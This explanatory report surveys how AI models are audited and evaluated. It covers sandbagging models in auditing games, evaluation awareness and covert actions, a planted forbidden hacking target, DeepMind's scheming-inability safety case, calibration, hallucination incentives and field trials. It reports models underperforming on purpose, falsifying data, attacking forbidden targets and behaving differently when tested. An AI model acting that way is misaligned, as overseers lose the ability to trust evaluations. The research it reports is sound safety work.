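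The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before testing to remove any sandbagging.

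### Planted flaws and natural ones

Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 9 real ones, they are finding about three quarters of the bugs, so the program probably had about 12 real ones, of which 3 remain. This assumes that planted and real bugs are equally easy to find, and nobody knows whether that is true of flaws in AI models.

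Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually from many sources, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did. Researchers also plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence, and auditors in these experiments usually know there is something to find.

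But a red team also chooses flaws that will be hard for the auditors to find, which ordinary training does not do. Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it in writing. A model that devised such a strategy itself might reveal it in its reasoning, or it might adapt and resist the auditors' methods.

The experiments are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many flaws an audit of a commercial model would miss. Even the comparisons depend on the models used. Across all tools, the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

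### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, meaning only inputs and outputs, they can run test sets and look for prompts that cause failures. With white-box access, they can also use the weights to search for such prompts more efficiently, study the model's internal mechanisms, and train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which lets them trace a problem to its source and choose better tests.

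Later experiments give some idea of how much these kinds of access help in practice. Reading a model's internals has helped less than one might expect. The results in *AuditBench* were mixed. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write simpler formulas that reproduced their predictions. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the networks. Permission to train the model has helped more, at least in the sandbagging game.

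Some "black-box" methods also require access that the public doesn't have. The best tool in *AuditBench* had the model continue raw text, without the usual division into user and assistant. It counts as black-box because it doesn't involve looking inside the model, but chatbot apps don't offer it, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

Some questions can't be answered without data from outside the model, however much access an auditor has. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed stroke models, each a possible medical discovery. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships drawn at random. GPT-6 Astra had described the models accurately, but the models had learned a lot of noise.

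### Models that can tell a test from real use

An audit can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being audited. The usual way to measure this *evaluation awareness* is to have a second AI model read the first model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Developers report the rates in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model and what they found.

| Model | Tests by | Share of samples with signs of awareness |
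|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Apollo Research | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic | about 13% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Apollo Research | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |

The figure for GPT-5 is from Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* and covers only awareness of being tested for *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure for Claude is from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, and those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests differed, so the closest comparison is between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo tested at the same reasoning effort. The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that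 the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned being tested, but Apollo Research found that differences between the test scenarios explained this. To learn whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to alter the awareness itself. Anthropic did so by suppressing features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were active in artificial-looking scenarios. The model then mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that a model's covert behaviour increased when his team removed remarks about testing from its reasoning. Either intervention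 might have had side effects, but the two methods differ and gave similar results.

Some evaluators have discounted their own results for this reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), omits the full results of one set of tests because Anthropic did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rate, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo task. That is a precise estimate of how the model behaves in Apollo's test, but Apollo said such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given its awareness and only three days of testing.

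A dispute over another GPT-6 Astra result shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target that the models were not permitted to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs. OpenAI replies, in effect, that this reasoning was largely about whether the problem was meant to be impossible, which is less damaging than recognising that the easier target was a trap. Neither side can rule out that the model recognised the trap without writing this down.

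More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra write that turn while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge shown the original and the simulated version mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, though those came from several different models.

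GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, notes that models from other developers have made the opposite mistake and attacked real systems after wrongly describing parts of them as simulated.

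### When only the user's identity changes

A model may respond to features of a situation that no tester thought to vary. *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examines one such feature, the user's apparent identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same questions from 280 apparent users, changing only the name, email address and professional background. The users were 70 prominent people in AI, 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

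The average effects were small. With prominent AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act on its stated choice in an ethical dilemma, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Invented colleagues at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

A few names had larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Of 24 models from several developers, 22 reported lower confidence when the user appeared to be her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. In a full repeat of the experiment with the Chinese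 model GLM-5.2, other names had the largest effects.

Each apparent user asked the same questions, so the user's apparent identity must have caused the shifts. In the main experiment, a second model found Claude commenting on who the user was in only 0.84% of trials and on being tested in 1.5%. When Zhong and colleagues switched off Claude's written reasoning, its confidence still fell by a little over one point for prominent AI figures.

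None of these shifts would matter much to a user, and most of the tasks measured the model's descriptions of itself rather than its performance. But safety tests usually feature invented people and companies, so they would not detect a model that behaved much worse towards particular real ones.

### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on test results to support the broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

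*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, based on about four person-months of work by six outside reviewers, disputes both steps of the safety case. Against the first, it cites accidents in which a single bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost at least $2 billion in Britain alone.

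DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers replied in a counter-case that employees are a poor comparison for AI systems, because AI systems work faster, can produce more than people have time to check, and can run as many copies that all make the same mistake at once.

In another counter-case, the reviewers asked whether Gemini's poor test scores were more likely if it lacked the abilities than if it had them. They judged that the scores moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The support was weak because the tests were narrow and overlapped, a model with better tools or a longer memory might do better, and DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini was deliberately underperforming.

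Their last counterargument was that product tests alone are never enough for a high-risk decision. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also examine how the manufacturer designs, checks and manages its work.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests, but they could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or meant it as research. For a release decision, they wanted a description of the whole system, including its tools and safeguards, and of who among Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. They also wanted an analysis of how harm could occur and a statement of what evidence would invalidate the safety case, since developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind argued were missing.

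The auditing experiments suggest two further kinds of evidence. DeepMind could train Gemini on a few correct solutions to the test tasks and report whether its scores rose sharply. It could also run the same tests on models with a planted, hidden ability and report how many of those models the tests caught.

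## Experiments on whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An audit can list a model's flaws, but a user needs to know how likely a particular answer is to be right. Researchers can check whether a system's confidence is well calibrated by comparing it with how often the system's answers turn out to be right, even if they don't understand how the system works.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence in that group was 20 percentage points too high. It also gives 300 answers with 60% confidence, of which 186 are right. That is 62%, a gap of 2 points. Researchers average such gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

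ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|confidence_b − accuracy_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which in this example is (100 × 0.20 + 300 × 0.02)/400 = 0.065. Researchers usually sort answers into ten confidence bands, and the choice of bands can change the result. The ECE is also noisy when groups are small. If 70 of a group's 100 answers are right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%.

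A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this problem. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, usually with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

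The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For the 100 answers above, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. With 70% confidence it would have been 0.21, the lowest possible score if every answer gets the same confidence. Exaggerating or understating confidence therefore doesn't improve the score.

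### Where confidence figures come from

The most direct source for a model's confidence is its *token probabilities*, the probabilities it assigns to possible next word-pieces. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results showing that GPT-4's were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after initial training but clearly less so after reinforcement learning. In small models, these probabilities can still separate right from wrong very well. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when models judged whether something was valid, which ranked valid cases above invalid ones with scores of 0.887 to 0.980. The smallest model's verdicts were right only 50% of the time because it switched from "no" to "yes" at the wrong point. Moving that point raised its accuracy to 81%.

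Users of a chatbot rarely see token probabilities, but they can ask it how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were almost impossible to answer from knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give an average Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) score, 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

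Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its score would have been 0.143, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 answers are "Austin", the confidence in Austin is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that this confidence closely matches accuracy in base models, although nobody trained them for it. Instruction training with reinforcement learning broke the match, and so did step-by-step reasoning. The paper proposes that confidence matches accuracy when a model can easily predict the spread of its own answers before it starts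 writing, which is harder if it has to work the answer out first. Measuring agreement also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

With white-box access, researchers can train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did this for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They had a model answer each question 50 times to estimate its success rate. In their main example, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with that rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state, but the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activations. The activations thus contained information about accuracy that the stated confidence hardly reflected.

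Miao and Ungar then steered the activations along the pattern for stated confidence. This moved one model's average confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%, although the model was only rating its confidence, not solving the problems. When they instead used the accuracy probe to set the stated confidence, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

Probes need access to a model's internal activations, and they do not always improve on simpler methods by enough to justify it. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe had a slightly better Brier score than a measure of how widely the model spread its token probabilities (0.204 against 0.214, where lower is better), but the simpler measure had the lower expected calibration error. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a probe raised the ranking score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights but by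 only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

No source of confidence is best in every case. Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better guide to accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which one appears better can depend on the measurement method, even for the same answers.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers, or *hallucinations*, to two stages of training. In the first, a base model learns to imitate text, but some facts in text follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, doesn't indicate her birthday. If the training data doesn't contain the date, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, but it will often produce one anyway.

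Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated base model makes false statements. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also classify them as true or false, by accepting those whose probability is above a threshold. A calibrated base model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts without a pattern, the rate of false statements is also at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because, as Turing showed, the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new.

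The limit applies to base models, and later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most tests give no credit for that answer, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. On such tests, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of short factual questions:

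| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Training on human preferences adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and a reward based on their ratings reflects that preference. A plausible made-up answer can then receive a higher reward than an honest "I don't know".

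### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

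In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rules in the questions themselves. The models abstained more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by answering nothing. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

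The researchers also tried a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted to rank high on a leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Developers can build the same incentive into training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-8B, after being trained with one such method, declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, mainly those it would otherwise have got wrong.

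The size of the reward matters, because a model can also learn to abstain from everything. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens when training gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. The training program compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, every attempted answer may be wrong, in which case abstaining scores higher and is reinforced. Once the model always abstains, all the responses get the same score, so none is reinforced and the model stops learning.

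Another approach is to reward accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to give an answer and a confidence q, and set the reward to

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. In general, the best average reward for an answer with probability p is p², which rises with p. The model therefore also has no reason to choose answers that are sure to be wrong just to make its confidence accurate. In tests on the kind of question used in training, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

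### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if those probabilities are poor.

Suppose a clinic has confirmed the diagnoses of nine past patients. The model had assigned these diagnoses probabilities of 92%, 85%, 80%, 71%, 66%, 54%, 40%, 31% and 15%. The clinic takes the lowest, 15%, as its threshold. For the next patient, the model assigns 60% to sleep apnoea, 20% to depression, 12% to anaemia and 8% to thyroid disease. The clinic keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%, so it lists sleep apnoea and depression.

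If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the lowest probability for the true diagnosis. The chance that the new patient falls below the threshold is at most 1 in 10, so the list includes the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. For n past cases and a target rate of 1 − α, the clinic would sort the probabilities from highest to lowest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th probability.

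This proof assumes nothing about how the model works. A worse model produces longer lists, but they include the right answer just as often.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of past patients the clinic might have used. With nine patients, about 1 set in 20 would give a threshold that covers fewer than 72% of future patients. With 999, the threshold would usually cover between 88% and 92%.

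It is also an average over future patients. If a fifth of the patients were older, the lists could include the right diagnosis for 95% of younger patients and only 70% of older ones and still reach 90% overall. The clinic can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each age group if it has enough past cases in each.

This approach cannot extend the guarantee to every individual. Without assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible kind of patient would generally have to give answers too broad to be useful. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani studied a weaker guarantee in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021). Suppose the clinic wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. It could aim for 99.5% coverage overall,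 because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions, such as that similar patients have similar risks.

The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot's free text, because there is no fixed list of possible answers. A developer can apply it to a batch of sampled answers, but all of them may be wrong.

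### New questions, long answers and long tasks

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee if new cases differ from the old ones, and other confidence figures can also become less reliable. Damani and colleagues measured this by training models on one set of questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, then testing them on six other sets, including mathematics and science. The first four rows of the table are different ways of getting confidence figures for the model rewarded only for right answers.

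| Source of confidence | ECE on the training task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated by the model trained with the calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The probe did well on the original questions, but on the new tasks even the best method was off by 21 points on average. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. Developers can often correct stated confidence by fitting a simple curve that maps it to actual accuracy, but they need graded examples from the new setting to do so.

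It is often unclear what a single confidence figure for a long answer refers to. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. A figure for each claim would be more useful, but somebody would have to separate the claims and grade them. Even if every claim is true, a long answer can still mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) includes oversimplification and a false impression of consensus among the faults that ordinary accuracy checks miss.

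Token probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct after a long chain of reasoning. Damani and colleagues found that their model usually reached an answer while reasoning, so it gave that answer a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have shown much larger errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

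| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact gaps are out of date. The researchers also tried telling the reviewers to look for bugs, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But the GPT reviewer lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad solutions. Fitting a curve to its original estimates reduced ECE much further, to 0.01. Those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, though, so the corrected figures were probably all close to 35%. A manager could use them to learn how often the agent succeeds, but they would hardly help her decide which solutions to check.

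Asking agents for their confidence earlier in a task does not correct their overconfidence. In the long tasks studied in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, but they succeeded in 31% of cases.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, improved a small agent's calibration by rewarding it for confidence that matched whether it eventually completed a simulated household task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, the agent could often identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Its confidence would therefore be more useful for choosing which tasks to give to a person than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

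### What an honest accuracy statement includes

An honest accuracy statement gives the conditions of the test along with the result. Here is an invented example: "In October 2026 we tested version 3.2 on 1,000 messages about sleep problems, drawn at random from those sent by adults in Britain. Two doctors judged the advice correct in 86% of cases (95% confidence interval: 84% to 88%)."

The *task* includes how the graders decided what was correct and how they counted refusals to answer. Without knowing how refusals were counted, a reader would think o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-thinking-mini. The *population* is the set of people and messages the developer sampled from. The figure may not hold for teenagers, or for adults who write in another language.

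The *date* matters because users' questions change, and so do the right answers when medical guidance changes. The *model version* matters because an update can change both accuracy and calibration. The description of the version should include the settings and tools the model used, since a chatbot with web search may do much better than the same model without it.

The *margin of error* has to reflect the number of independent cases. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their 200 questions three times and reported how much the results varied between runs, which leaves out the luck involved in choosing the questions. If the 200 questions were a random sample of some larger set, Gemini's 82.7% would have a margin of about 5 points either way. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of agents, accounts for this luck by resampling whole tasks. The researchers draw tasks at random from the test, allowing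 repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this 1,000 times and use the range of the middle 95% of results as the margin.

A developer that publishes a calibration figure should state where the confidence values came from, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Well-calibrated token probabilities don't help a patient who sees only the words "I'm 90% sure", and how she reacts to those words is a separate question.

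## Studies that compare test results with performance in use

A hospital that buys an AI system has different patients from those in the developer's tests, and its staff will use the output in their own way. Somebody has to measure the system's accuracy again under the new conditions to find out how close it comes to the developer's figure. Researchers have made such comparisons for hospital software, chatbots and coding assistants.

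### From one hospital to another

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them early. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hundreds of US hospitals, added a model to its software that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis during their stay. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about four times out of five.

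In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model gave no alert for 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it gave an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

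*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of this version have produced figures from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Both the hospitals and the evaluators' methods differ. Many evaluators judge the model by each patient's highest score. If they include scores from after the doctors suspected sepsis, they credit the model with identifying cases the doctors had already noticed.

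Alerts can also be less reliable in a new hospital if sepsis is rarer there, even if the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well. Suppose it catches 80% of sepsis cases and gives false alarms for 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so 30% of alerts are right. If only 1% have it, there are 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 7% are right, and staff would have good reason to start ignoring them.

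Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But it also reports large differences between institutions, and that the model produced many alerts, of which a low share were correct.

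Local training probably helped, but Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of local training. Local training also means that hospitals now run different models under the same name, so a fifth health system can't assume that its version will perform as well as those at the other four.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model's performance in use can differ from its test score even if the developer tested carefully. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use.

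They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. In the early days, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If the observed rate is 0.2, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the data as well as a β of 0.45 with a D of 4. Yet in the standard model of epidemics, the disease eventually infects 94% of the population with the first pair and 73% with the second. Even perfectly accurate early case counts cannot show which pair is right.

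D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting numbers, and they scored almost the same on ordinary test images. Their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data. A developer who chose a copy by its test score would in effect have chosen at random. Testing on images from the other camera would have exposed the difference, but someone would first have had to suspect that the camera mattered.

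### Chatbots alone and chatbots with users

In most medical tests of chatbots, the chatbot receives a complete description of the case, but in ordinary use, a person who may not know which symptoms matter has to describe them and then decide what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy falls when people use chatbots this way.

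Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions worth considering. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

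The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenarios, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model. Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, while the control group did so in a little under half. The groups did about equally badly at choosing what to do, with 43% of answers correct, compared with 56.3% for the chatbots alone.

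The transcripts show some of what went wrong. The researchers read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. The participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and participants were not good at picking out the right ones. When two people described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

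A trial with 1,298 people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted its results. They gave the chatbots 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

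The chatbots in this trial are more than two years old, and a newer one that asks about missing symptoms could do much better. But a good score on exam questions or with simulated patients would be weak evidence that it does, since neither test revealed the original problem. Simulated patients may also have improved, but confirming that would require comparing them with real patients.

How much a language model helps may depend heavily on what the user already knows. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and those without one in 32.4%. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings to mention and can recognise a plausible answer. That may explain why they benefited when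 the public did not, although the two trials also used different cases.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested coding assistants on experienced programmers' ordinary work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

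Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, this time with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
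|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others refused to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

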